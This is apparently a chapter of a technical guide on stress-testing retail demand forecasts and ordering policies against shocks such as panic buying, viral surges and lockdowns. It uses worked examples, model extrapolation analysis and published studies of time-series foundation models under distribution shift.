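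Replay is safest for weeks when both the old and new policies have stock to sell. There may be few such weeks in a severe shock, and the tester then has to write down an assumption about what customers do when an item is out of stock, and test how the results change as that assumption varies.

### Transplanting a shock from elsewhere

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes using Italy's lockdown to adjust French demand forecasts while the shock was still under way. Italy had locked down about a week before France. The researchers, at the French electricity company EDF, fitted a model to Italian electricity use in normal years, then adjusted it to the first Italian lockdown data. They scaled the adjustment by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added it to their French model.

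On the first two days of the French lockdown, the transplanted model had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadjusted model. Over the first month, its average error was 4.11%, compared with 4.83%. But from mid-April to early June, its error was 6.09%, about twice the unadjusted model's 3.12%, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption.

That is a serious failure for a forecaster, though Obst and colleagues intended the Italian data to help only until French data arrived. It matters less for a tester, because a test scenario only has to be something that could happen. Still, the result suggests copying the start of a shock separately from its recovery, and trying several speeds of recovery.

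Before applying one product's demand pattern to another, the tester should consider why people buy each product. The tester should copy the ratio to normal sales, so the German toilet tissue peak of 311% of normal becomes 124 units for a product that normally sells 40. The slump that followed the peak should be copied only for goods that households can store. Fresh milk might sell out in the same week as toilet tissue, but households cannot store a two-month supply and buy less while they use it up.

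### Changing a real series by a chosen amount

When no past shock is severe enough, the tester can write a formula for one and apply it to ordinary sales data. Suppose the example item sold 92, 118, 105 and 81 units in four real weeks. If the surge multiplies demand by 10 in the first week, then by 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, the test figures are 920, 649, 341 and 172. Starting from real sales preserves their normal week-to-week variation.

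Multiplication assumes that the surge is larger in a busy week. If the extra buyers are unrelated to the usual ones, it is better to add 900, 450, 225 and 112.5 units, which gives totals of 992, 568, 330 and 193.5.

The timing of the shock needs to vary too. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for production planning, places the same shock early, midway and late in each run. It also has two versions of a new product's introduction, one in which the change appears in the forecast data beforehand and one in which it comes at a random, hidden time. A retailer could use the first approach for a lockdown with a published start date and the second for a viral video.

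To compare policies fairly, testers should give them identical shocks. In *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026), every policy faces the same customers, shock timing and random supply problems, so any difference in results must come from the policy.

The main advantage of this method is that the tester can double the size of a shock without changing anything else. The main weakness is that the tester has invented the shock, so the result is only as reliable as the formula.

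### A framework for recording the tests

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose a standard form for such tests. A conventional forecasting test consists of a history and the values that followed it. Zhao and colleagues would have each test carry five things, shown here for a surge in the example item:

- the stressed input, which is the sales history with the first weeks of the surge added
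- the target, which is the demand the model should forecast
- the scenario parameters, such as a peak of 10 times normal and an excess that halves every week
- the operator, which is the formula that turned the ordinary series into the stressed one
- a difficulty level calculated from the parameters.

The parameters of a test scenario have to be quantities that an expert in the field would recognise, such as the length of a shock. They should describe a mechanism, and a tester should be able to combine them, for example to join a surge in demand to a supply failure. Scenarios should get predictably harder as the parameters increase.

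Zhao and colleagues sort failures by whether they are temporary or lasting, and by whether they affect one series or several.

| Family | What changes | Example for the item |
|---|---|---|
| Local shock | One series, for a limited time | Demand jumps tenfold and returns to 100 |
| Dependency fracture | The relationship between series | Page views jump but purchases hardly move |
| Regime transition | One series, lastingly, often with missing data | Average demand steps up to 160 while the shelf is often empty |
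| Cascading failure | Linked series, with one fault causing the next | A late delivery empties the shelf, so recorded sales, the forecast and the next order all fall |

Under their six principles, test designers should publish the parameters and difficulty of every test, cover all four families, and include each family at several levels of difficulty. They should vary real changes separately from faults in the record, and apply them to real or simulated base series. They should report results by family, parameter and difficulty instead of as one average.

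Separating real changes from faults in the record is especially useful for retailers. A tester can run the same surge twice, once with the forecasting model receiving the true demand and once with it receiving only the sales that the available stock allowed. The difference in forecast error is then due to censored demand.

Zhao and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no experiments. They do not show that their tests rank models differently from ordinary tests, or that passing their tests predicts good performance in a real shock. They answer three objections, with mixed success.

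One objection is that larger models trained on more data will learn to handle shocks anyway. Zhao and colleagues reply that the failures that matter are new by definition, and that a correct forecast of a past crisis does not show whether it came from understanding or memorization. The leakage experiments support the second point well. The first goes too far, because some damaging shocks repeat a known pattern, as Germany's second wave of panic buying did. The paper leaves open whether larger models cope better with new shocks. Leakage can also affect constructed tests, because some forecasting models are pretrained on artificial series, which could include spikes made by a very similar formula.

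The case for using invented shocks as well as historical ones is that a test is valid if it has the right structure, whatever its source, and that real disasters are too rare to provide enough cases. Developers of self-driving cars test with constructed scenarios for this reason. The main evidence for which structure is right is still historical, so a sensible safeguard is to check that the formula can reproduce a known shock before using it to make new ones. For example, a formula in which demand surges and then fades back to 100 could not reproduce the German toilet tissue figures, which fell to 35. It would need another parameter for purchases that people had brought forward.

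The last objection is that developers will tune their models to any published parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping some combinations secret, and argue that tuning to a test with open parameters is at least easier to notice. Secrecy helps, but a model tuned to surges that halve every week will do well however high the secret peak is. The tester should therefore keep some shapes secret too, such as a surge that stays high for a month and then stops.

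### Choosing the parameters

In the spring of 2020, companies had to guess the size and timing of a shock before they had sales figures. Nikolopoulos, Punia and colleagues tried to estimate both for Germany, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Forecasting and planning during a pandemic* (2020).

The researchers began by forecasting the growth in COVID-19 cases. One of their methods compares a country's case curve so far with those of other countries, picks the most similar ones and averages their latest growth rates. In weekly forecasts, the version that averaged all countries had an error 64% lower than repeating the last value, though the researchers could make only six weekly forecasts for each country. For Germany, repeating the last value, with or without a small trend, worked best.

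Next they needed a substitute for sales data. For groceries they used the number of Google searches for bread, meat and vegetables, and they chose similar terms for electronics, fashion and cars. They then fitted the equation

excess demand = a × earlier growth in cases + n × lockdown,

where the lockdown term is 1 during a lockdown or travel ban and 0 otherwise. With this they simulated a three-week lockdown starting in week 1, 2 or 3, and a case with no lockdown. Excess demand for groceries was higher the earlier the lockdown began.

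Much of this result comes from the equation, which adds the same amount n on every day of lockdown. The estimates are also unstable. Adding the lockdown term changed a from 14.3 to 26.1 for German groceries, from 16.4 to 8.9 for Indian groceries, and from 4.2 to −30.3 for German fashion. Case growth and lockdowns changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

The regressions also have no constant term, so n includes some of the normal level of searches unless the researchers had already subtracted it. This would explain why n is strongly positive even for fashion and cars, for which Nikolopoulos and colleagues project falling demand. Search interest is also a rough measure of purchases, since someone who looks up bread may want a recipe.

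A tester can still borrow the procedure. They can use countries hit earlier to estimate how long a shock might last, treat search data as an early sign of which products are affected, and simulate several lockdown dates rather than just one. The size of the shock should come from sales data where they exist. The start of the rush and the start of the lockdown should be separate parameters, since German shoppers stocked up in advance that autumn.

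### A viral surge

Suppose a video makes the example item popular overnight. Demand peaks at 10 times normal, and the excess over 100 units halves each week. Demand is 1,000, 550, 325 and 212.5 units in the first four weeks, and the surge adds 1,800 units in total.

The shop starts the first week with 129 units on hand and 100 due the following week. In this example, the forecast stays at 100, the order-up-to level stays at 329, and customers who find nothing go elsewhere. In week 1 the shop sells its 129 units, so on the next Monday it orders 129 more, which arrive in week 4. It receives and sells 100 units in each of weeks 2 and 3, then sells the 129 in week 4. The table shows the same calculation for milder and more severe surges, the largest of which exceeds the 14-fold rise reported for Little Moons.

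| Peak, times normal | Demand, weeks 1 to 4 | Recorded sales, weeks 1 to 4 | Share of demand recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200, 150, 125, 112.5 | 129, 100, 100, 112.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 300, 200, 150, 125 | 129, 100, 100, 125 | 59% |
| 5 | 500, 300, 200, 150 | 129, 100, 100, 129 | 40% |
| 10 | 1,000, 550, 325, 212.5 | 129, 100, 100, 129 | 22% |
| 20 | 2,000, 1,050, 575, 337.5 | 129, 100, 100, 129 | 12% |

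The sales records for the three largest surges are identical, so no model could tell the surges apart using sales alone. A test that feeds the model the true demand of 1,000 leaves out this difficulty. The simulation has to calculate each week's sales from the stock that the system's own earlier orders provided, and give the model only those sales and any stockout records or page views it would have in real use.

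Delivery delays matter just as much. The first order that can respond to the surge goes out on the Monday of week 2 and arrives in week 4. By then, customers have already demanded 1,575 of the 1,800 extra units. A policy that reacts strongly to the peak will receive most of its extra stock after those customers have gone, so this scenario mainly tests for over-ordering. If the surge instead settled permanently at 400, the same large order could be a good one. The tester should include both endings, since the opening weeks may look the same.

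Demand and supply can also be linked, because other shops will be ordering the product too and the supplier may ship only half of each order. The 129 units due in week 4 then become about 65, so recorded sales that week are a third below normal even though demand is more than twice normal.

The tester also has to decide how many unserved customers return. Madeka and colleagues cite an estimate of 15–23%. In week 1 of the tenfold surge, 871 units of demand go unmet. If 15–23% of that demand returned in week 2, demand that week would be about 681–750 units instead of 550. People chasing a fad may be more or less patient than ordinary shoppers, so a wider range is worth testing.

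### A lockdown with slower deliveries

In the second scenario, a lockdown of unknown length cuts demand for the item to a chosen fraction of normal and doubles the lead time from two weeks to four. The longer lead time raises the order-up-to level, because the stock now has to cover five weeks instead of three, while the lower demand reduces it. The table gives the right level for each case, assuming that the standard deviation of demand falls in proportion to the average.

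| Demand, % of normal | Level with the normal two-week lead time | Level with a four-week lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 329 | 538 |
| 80 | 263 | 430 |
| 60 | 197 | 323 |
| 40 | 132 | 215 |
| 20 | 66 | 108 |

When demand falls to 60%, the two changes almost cancel out. The right level is 323, close to the normal 329, so a system that responded to neither change would appear to be handling the lockdown well. Testing each change separately would reveal the failure, because the right level is 197 in one test and 538 in the other. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2025), a study of car supply chains, tested changes separately, doubling demand in one scenario and increasing supply disruption in another. But separate tests miss problems that arise only when both change together, so a tester needs the two separate tests and a combined one.

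One such problem appears in the first month. Suppose demand falls to 60 units a week, and the longer lead time applies to every order from the first Monday on. The 100 units already on their way arrive in week 2, but nothing arrives in weeks 3 or 4. The shop begins with 129 units and sells 60 in each of the first three weeks, which leaves 49 for week 4. It runs out that week even though demand is well below normal. Recorded sales are 60, 60, 60 and 49, which looks like a further fall in demand, and a model that uses sales as its measure of demand will forecast too little.

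Not knowing how long a shock will last matters most when the shock ends. The tester can run the scenario for 2, 6, 12 and 26 weeks without giving the system the end date, and let demand and supply recover at different times. If demand returns to 100 while deliveries still take four weeks, a shop that had correctly settled at 323 units is 215 short of the level it needs. If deliveries speed up first, it has 126 units too many, about two weeks of sales at the reduced rate.

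### Searching for the mildest change that breaks the system

A fixed ladder shows roughly where a system begins to fail, and a search program can find the point more exactly. The tester first has to define failure. A real test needs a proper pass criterion, but in this illustration the shop fails if it meets less than 70% of demand over four weeks. In the viral scenario, the shop with the fixed level of 329 passes at a peak of twice normal, where it meets 75%, and fails at three times normal, where it meets 59%. The program then tests the midpoint, 2.5, where the shop fails with 66%, and next 2.25, where it just passes with 70.1%. A few more steps would confirm that the limit is only slightly above 2.25.

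From this, a manager learns that the shop can absorb a little more than a doubling of demand. The tester also doesn't have to guess which severity will be interesting. But a search can take thousands of simulated runs when several parameters vary, and someone has to decide what "mildest" means. Without a common scale of severity, it is hard to rank a doubling for one week against a 30% rise for two months.

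The choice of what the program may change is even more important. Researchers who test the robustness of forecasting models often let a program make small changes to the input data, within a fixed limit, to cause the largest possible error. For the example item, it might add three units to one past week and take two from another. Zhao and colleagues object that such changes have no physical meaning. These changes can still expose a model that is too sensitive to small recording errors, but they reveal little about how it would respond to a lockdown. If the program instead searches over the size, length and timing of a shock, it produces cases that a buyer can recognise and judge. This search also needs limits, or it may return a combination that could never occur or one that only exploits a mistake in the simulator.

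Halving the interval also works only if the system gets steadily worse as the shock grows, which is not true in the lockdown scenario. With a four-week lead time, a system that stays at 329 has far too little stock when demand is normal, about the right amount when demand is 60% of normal, and far too much at 20%. A program that started at 60% and tried only small changes would find no fault. It is safer to test a coarse grid of values first, then search between neighbouring values where the system passes at one and fails at the other.

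## Testing the forecasting model: how it extrapolates

A forecasting model returns a number for any input, including sales far above anything in its training data. The number depends mainly on the type of model, and a tester can often work it out by hand before running a scenario. But in the viral scenario, empty shelves keep recorded sales close to normal, so almost any model will forecast a roughly normal week. To find out how a model extrapolates, the tester also has to give it the true demand.

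### Averages and trends

A moving average forecasts the mean of the last few weeks. If demand for the example item steps from 100 to 160, a four-week average forecasts 115 after one week at the new level, then 130, 145 and 160. Exponential smoothing gives the latest week a fixed weight and spreads the rest over all earlier weeks, with older weeks counting for less. With a weight of 20% on the latest week, its forecast reaches only 135 after four weeks.

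Neither method can forecast more than the highest sales in its history, but both lag behind sales when they rise and when they fall. In the German toilet tissue figures, where normal sales are 100, a four-week average would have peaked at 224 for the week of 23 March, when sales had already dropped to 146. Two weeks later, it would have forecast 190 when sales were 36.

A trend model fits a line through recent weeks' sales and continues it without limit. A line fitted to the four weeks up to 16 March rises by about 50 a week, so it forecasts 349, 398 and 448 for the next three weeks. Actual sales were 146, 71 and 36. A line fitted to the four weeks up to 6 April falls so steeply that it forecasts −84 for the following week, which most software would turn into zero. A common precaution is to damp the trend. If each rise is 80% of the one before, a first rise of 50 can add no more than 50 /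 (1 − 0.8) = 250 units in total.

Linear models can also forecast far too high because of their other inputs. Suppose 2,000 page views normally bring 100 sales, and a video raises views to 40,000. A model that multiplies views by 5% forecasts 2,000 units. If only one in 200 of the extra visitors buys, demand is 290, and the forecast is about seven times too high in the first week.

### Decision trees

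A decision tree uses rules such as "last week's sales were above 130" to sort past weeks into groups called leaves. *SETAR-Tree* (2022) explains that the forecast for a new week is the average outcome of the past weeks in the same leaf. Trees are common in retail forecasting. Many of the top entries in the M5 competition, which used Walmart sales data, relied on LightGBM, a program that combines many small trees.

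Suppose the item's history contains ten weeks with sales above 130, and sales in the weeks that followed averaged 104. The tree forecasts 104 whether the latest week's sales were 135, 400 or 4,000 units. LightGBM and similar programs add up the corrections from successive trees, so their forecast can fall slightly outside the range of the training data, but it still stops changing once the input passes the last threshold.

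This ceiling depends on what else is in the training data. When a retailer trains one model on many products, as the winner of the VN2 competition did, a week of 400 units may fall into a leaf full of products that always sell about 400, and the forecast will be close to 400. For a best-seller, the model has no higher-selling products to learn from, so a tester should include some of the retailer's fastest-selling items.

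*Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) points out the same weakness in M5's total sales, which rose over 1,941 days, and addresses it by modeling trend and seasonality separately from the trees. According to *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), fitting separate trend and seasonal models to each series works poorly for series without clear trends and is hard to maintain across many products. It also brings back the risk of extending a trend too far. The trees can instead predict next week's sales as a multiple of the recent average, so that the forecast has no fixed ceiling in units. If the recent average is 400 and the trees output 1.02, the forecast is 408.

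### Neural networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the network's output is made of straight pieces joined at corners. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line outside the training range, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks. Both proofs assume an idealised form of training. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reach a similar conclusion from the architecture alone, because the outermost straight piece continues indefinitely.

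The slope of that last piece may be based on very little data. Suppose a network forecasts 100 after any week of up to 120 units and adds 0.4 for each unit above that. A second network, trained on the same data from a different random start, subtracts 0.1 for each of those units instead. After a week of 140 units, they forecast 108 and 98, and a normal accuracy test would barely distinguish them. After a week of 1,000 units, they forecast 452 and 12.

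More ordinary data would not determine which slope is right. Rocha and colleagues fitted small networks with at most twelve corners to the curve x², using between 5 and 150 training points. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the networks placed their corners better. Extra quiet weeks would similarly improve forecasts of quiet weeks, but they would not show what follows a week of 1,000 units.

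Other architectures extrapolate differently. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias* finds that polynomial networks, which multiply their inputs together, follow a curve of higher degree. If such a network adds 0.01 times the square of the amount by which sales exceed 100, it adds 16 units after a week of 140 and 8,100 after a week of 1,000. The formula of a single unit doesn't always show how the whole network will extrapolate. A GELU unit, a smoothed version of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but when Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network, its output diverged from the target on both sides.

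Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* found that networks extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear. If one in 20 page views led to a sale at any volume of traffic, the network could accurately forecast sales in a week when a product goes viral.

### A shock that returns a year later

Models that use the time of year can forecast a repeat of a shock that is over. Suppose the example item followed the German toilet tissue figures in 2020 and sold 100 units a week in the two years before. A model that averages the same week over three years forecasts (100 + 100 + 311) / 3 = 170 for the third week of March 2021. For the week four weeks later, it forecasts 78, because the average also includes the slump of 2020.

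Giving more weight to recent years helps a model adapt after a lasting change, but it makes this false seasonality worse. With the weights from the VN2 system (1, 0.5 and 0.25), the two forecasts become 221 and 63. The real system was more complex than a weighted average, but it relied heavily on the week of the year, so it could have been vulnerable to the same error.

A test that stops when demand returns to normal will miss this. The tester should continue the scenario for at least 13 months, with routine retraining, and run it again without the shock but with everything else identical. Any difference between the two forecasts for the following March then comes from the shock's lasting effect on the model. Fildes and colleagues' indicator variables should remove most of that difference, if someone has marked the right weeks.

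### Models that rescale every window

Many time-series foundation models standardise a window of recent sales by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The network forecasts on that scale, and the software then converts the forecast back into units. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) show the implications of this scaling in *Severe but Harmless*.

Let x be the window, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, which must be above zero. Let g be the network, whatever it computes. The forecast is

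f(x) = s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a × m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a × s(x). The network's input becomes

(ax + b − a × m(x) − b) / (a × s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

which is what it was before, so its output is unchanged too. Converting back into units gives

f(ax + b) = a × s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a × m(x) + b = a × f(x) + b.

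Suppose sales in the window are 80, 100 and 120, and the model forecasts 104. If each sales figure is 60 higher, the model must forecast 164. If each is doubled, it must forecast 208. A tester can run this check on any model. Bishi and colleagues ran it on Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. Doubling the input to Chronos-2 exactly doubled its forecast. Adding 1,000 to the input changed its average error by 0.78%, which they attributed to rounding. TimesFM's deviations were negligible.

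So once the whole window comes from the new level, a model of this kind forecasts as well at 160 units a week as it did at 100, provided that the pattern around the average is the same. In the week of the change, the window contains only old sales, so the forecast is still about 100. The window then contains both levels for a period that lasts a year if the window is 52 weeks long. The formula doesn't determine how fast the forecast adjusts during that period, which depends on what the network learned in training.

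The formula implies that, after steady sales, a single jump changes the forecast in proportion to its size. Suppose sales have been exactly 100 every week, and the last value in the window is 100 + d. This window is d times a row of zeros ending in 1, plus 100, so the forecast must be 100 + c × d, where c is the model's forecast for the row of zeros ending in 1. If c is 0.5, the model forecasts 120 after a week of 140, and 2,050 after someone mistypes 400 as 4,000. Unlike a tree's forecasts, the model's have no upper limit. Real sales vary from week to week, so small jumps don't follow the rule exactly, but large ones come close.

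The table compares the simplified models when every earlier week was 100. It shows the forecast for the third week ahead, when an order placed now would arrive.

| Model | After a week of 140 | After a week of 400 | After a false record of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week average | 110 | 175 | 1,075 |
| Four-week trend | 164 | 580 | 6,340 |
| Decision tree | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| ReLU network with a last slope of 0.4 | 108 | 212 | 1,652 |
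| Standardising model with c = 0.5 | 120 | 250 | 2,050 |

None of these models is best in every case. The tree's forecast doesn't respond to the typing error, but it also doesn't respond to real growth. If demand has settled permanently at 400, the forecast will be 296 units too low every week until someone retrains the tree.

### Which shifts do harm: a test on traffic data

If a model removes the level of its input, the size of a change in level should be a poor predictor of how much its forecasts worsen. Bishi and colleagues tested this on road traffic, using 1,248 sensors in three Californian datasets. In each dataset they created three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one set of sensors to sensors elsewhere. Chronos-2 and TimesFM received 512 past readings and forecast the next 12 without further training.

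They used the Wasserstein-1 distance as their main measure of severity. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between values after both samples are sorted and paired in order, lowest with lowest. The distance between weekly sales of 80, 100 and 120 and weekly sales of 140, 160 and 180 is 60. The distance between 80, 100, 120 and 120, 100, 80 is zero, although one series rises and the other falls.

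| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, speed | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, speed | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego, vehicles | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
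| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Distances are comparable only within a dataset. In San Diego, the mildest shift by this measure was the only harmful one. Two other measures of severity were no better at predicting harm. On San Diego weekdays, Chronos-2 and TimesFM were both more accurate than a plain historical average. On weekends, the average was more accurate, with an error of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 26.14 for Chronos-2 and 23.82 for TimesFM.

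The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20), so the data do not establish that larger shifts are safer. TimesFM's increase of 8.4% could be due to chance. Some of the large improvements also come from the choice of error measure, since absolute error tends to fall when there is less traffic to forecast. Chronos-2's absolute error on San Diego's off-peak traffic fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63%. A falling average error could mislead a retailer in the same way when a lockdown cuts demand from 100 to 20 units.

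Almost all of Chronos-2's weekend failure in San Diego came on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was 2% higher. A likely reason is the length of the input window, whose 512 readings cover a little over five days in San Diego. A forecast made at noon on Saturday uses data going back only to early Monday, which includes almost no weekend traffic. By Sunday, the window includes all of Saturday. If so, this is a smaller version of the problem in the first week after a shock. But window length cannot fully explain the Saturday errors, because the windows in the other two datasets were even shorter and weekends there were no harder to forecast.

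### Attempts to repair the weekend failure

Bishi and colleagues then tried to repair the forecasts for San Diego weekends with an adapter that adjusts Chronos-2 with one small training step on each new window. They had registered in advance a prediction that the adapter would remove at least 10% of the extra error. They had revised this prediction before training any adapter, because the original assumed that Chronos-2 would get worse under most shifts. On weekday validation data, the adapter reduced the training loss by 13.1%. But on weekends, the average error rose from 26.14 to 27.80, and forecasts were worse at every horizon.

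For comparison, Graph WaveNet, a conventional traffic model, had a weekend error of 15.35 when retrained on a random sample that included weekends, and 29.27 when retrained on the same number of examples from weekdays only. Adding more weekday examples lowered the error to 24.67, still far worse than with the smaller sample that included weekends.

Without retraining, a simple rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends reduced the error over the whole test period to 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone. A retailer could use such a rule for Christmas or for a lockdown with a published start date, if it has earlier cases to help it choose the better model. It could not plan this way for a viral video, which comes without notice. The adapter's failure suggests that a model that keeps learning won't necessarily learn the right thing during a shock.

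### Growth, steps and early signs

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation models on patterns so simple that failures are easy to interpret. Its benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, generates series from 28 formulas, including straight lines, exponential growth, waves and random steps. Chronos-2, Moirai (Salesforce) and Toto (Datadog) received 208 values from each series and forecast the next 48.

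All three models' forecasts were biased towards the historical mean. On trends and waves, a forecast without this bias should fall between the historical mean and the actual value about half the time. Chronos-2's did so 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%. If the example item sells 100, 150, 225 and 338 units, its mean is 203 and continued growth would bring 506. A forecast of 400 would show the same bias and be 106 units too low.

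The models also responded weakly to exponential growth, with forecasts that moved about half as much from step to step as the actual series. Chronos-2's error was still only 37% as large as the error from repeating the last value. A muted response can help in retail, because the growth in a panic or a fad soon stops. It would have made the German trend forecasts above more accurate.

The random-step series are the closest to a regime shift, since the level stays constant, jumps and stays constant again. On these, all three models did worse than repeating the last value. Chronos-2's error was 14% higher, and Moirai's and Toto's were 4% higher. When the researchers added an unrelated second series as an input, Moirai's and Toto's errors rose to about twice the error from repeating the last value, while Chronos-2's barely changed. Moirai's and Toto's figures are almost identical in this part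 of the test, possibly because of something in the shared set-up rather than the models themselves.

For a retailer, the models' most serious weakness may be that they neglect leading indicators. In one test, the models also received a copy of the target series that ran 48 steps ahead, so the input already contained the values they had to forecast. On random walks, this only reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. A rise in page views or searches before a surge in demand is a much noisier signal. Chronos-2 did use future values when it received them as known in advance, the way a retailer would enter a planned price cut.

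The results on real data were similar. On the Delaware River, a surge takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges. Adding readings from the upstream gauge cut the scaled error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, from 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2's error fell only from 7.16 to 6.74, which left the two models almost level. In a second test, both models received NVIDIA's share price 16 days in advance. DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6.3%. DLinear had trained on each dataset and Chronos-2 had not, so these comparisons partly reflect that difference in training.

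Further training repaired individual weaknesses in Chronos-2:

- Training on simple trends reduced the pull to the mean on exponential series by 26% and kept good results on the other trends.
- Training on exponential series alone improved percentage error and two measures of movement by more than 50%, so standardising the input does not make growth impossible to forecast.
- Training with leading indicators improved the median error by 17–24%, depending on the measure.
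- Training on all 28 patterns together improved the median error by only 1.4–4.6%, and the model still made little use of leading indicators.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture but acknowledge that longer or different training might help. Whatever the cause, a retailer that retrains a model on surges should repeat the tests on ordinary weeks, in case the model has become worse at forecasting them.

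### Slow sellers and the median

*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested twelve foundation models on retail data, taxi trips and web traffic, but not on a shock. The retail data came from M5, the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita and customers' purchases on Amazon. At least 40% of the values in each series were zero. The models forecast the next 64 days, or 64 hours for taxis. The paper scored them on whether their forecasts were higher on days with activity than on days without, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

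No model on any dataset scored more than 0.031 above a simple reference such as a seasonal average. On M5, the middle-ranking model scored 0.005 below the reference.

One cause is that seven of the models output the median of their predicted distribution, which is zero when a sale is less likely than not. Suppose a slow-selling item sells three units on 10% of days, and a minor trend raises this to 45% of days. Average demand rises from 0.3 to 1.35 units a day, but the median forecast stays at zero. Over the 21 days that the stock must cover, the daily medians add up to zero, while expected demand is about 28 units. The tester should therefore check which number the ordering policy receives. The mean would show the increase, as would a high enough quantile of total demand over the 21 days.

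The five models that report something other than the median gained equally little, so the median is not the only problem. The models contain more information than their forecasts show. When Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a simple classifier on the internal values of six models, it beat the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. They also warn that some of Favorita's zeros may be stockouts, in which case a model that correctly predicted demand would score worse.

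### Forecasting through the pandemic

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested models on a real shock. It forecast annual growth in New Zealand's GDP and three sectors of its economy, one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024. Each forecast used only earlier values of the same series. The paper compared versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT (from Nixtla) with ARIMA, a standard statistical model, and with persistence, which repeats the last value.

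Errors rose sharply for every model in 2020–2022. The largest Moirai model's average error for GDP growth rose from 0.15 percentage points in the three years before the pandemic to 2.54 during it. Persistence did worse, at 6.42. But the pandemic period has only 12 quarters, and no foundation model's advantage over persistence was statistically significant at the 5% level in any of the four series.

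Jetwiriyanon and colleagues report that forecasts overshot as the shock subsided and stayed biased for some quarters. In goods-producing industries, TimeGPT's average error in 2023–2024 was 3.85, more than twice the 1.71 of a persistence forecast. The largest Moirai models did better than both.

Annual growth rates also produce a false boom the year after a temporary fall. If output falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, growth is first −15% and then +17.6%, although nothing unusual happened in the second year. A retailer that feeds year-on-year growth into its model will have the same false boom in its input data.

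Jetwiriyanon and colleagues consider the foundation models broadly resilient, and Moirai's results are impressive. But they acknowledge that the series may have been in the models' training data, so the good results cannot count as passing the test.

### From traffic and GDP to groceries

The algebra of standardisation holds for any series, including grocery sales, but the 29% figure does not carry over from traffic. A traffic sensor counts every car that passes, whereas a shop cannot record more sales than it has stock. A few months of traffic data also contain enough weekends for a model to learn from, but no retailer has data from a few dozen lockdowns.

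Synthetic series are most useful for finding faults. A model that handles clean steps badly is unlikely to do better when noise and empty shelves obscure them, but good results on clean data are only mildly reassuring. Economic series contain a real shock, but they average over an entire country. A quarterly total would have hidden most of the rise and fall in German toilet tissue sales. None of these studies tests a foundation model on a shock to the sales of individual products.

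A retailer can fill part of that gap with a short experiment. It takes an ordinary product, raises its weekly demand in the data from 100 to 160, keeps it there, and requests a forecast after each new week. It then counts the weeks until the forecast is within 10% of the new level, or at least 144. The four-week average takes three weeks, and exponential smoothing with a weight of 20% takes six. If a foundation model needs longer than the simple average, it is a poor choice for the first weeks of a lasting change, however well it scores on ordinary data. Repeating the experiment with a single week at 160, followed by a return to 100, shows how much error that speed causes when the change turns out to be an outlier.

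## Testing the ordering policy: how forecast errors become orders

An ordering policy can turn a forecast error into a larger error in the order sent to the supplier. Suppose the example item sells 100 units a week until demand jumps to 500 for one week. The forecast is the average of the last four weeks, and the safety stock stays at 29 units. The size of the next order depends on what the unserved customers do and on how the shop records their demand.

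### One surge, two orders

The shop begins the surge week with 129 units on hand and 200 on order, so its inventory position is 329. If customers who find the shelf empty wait for a later delivery, the week's full demand of 500 units is subtracted from the position, which falls to −171. Average demand over the last four weeks rises to (100 + 100 + 100 + 500) / 4 = 200 units. Three weeks of demand at that rate plus 29 units of safety stock give an order-up-to level of 629, so the shop orders 629 − (−171) = 800 units.

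If the customers go elsewhere, the shop sells its 129 units and records demand of 129. The position falls to 200, the average rises only to 107, and the new level is 351, so the shop orders 151 units.

The table adds a shop that loses the customers but estimates their demand correctly, perhaps from page views. The last two rows show what each shop should have ordered, with the same safety stock, if it had known future demand.

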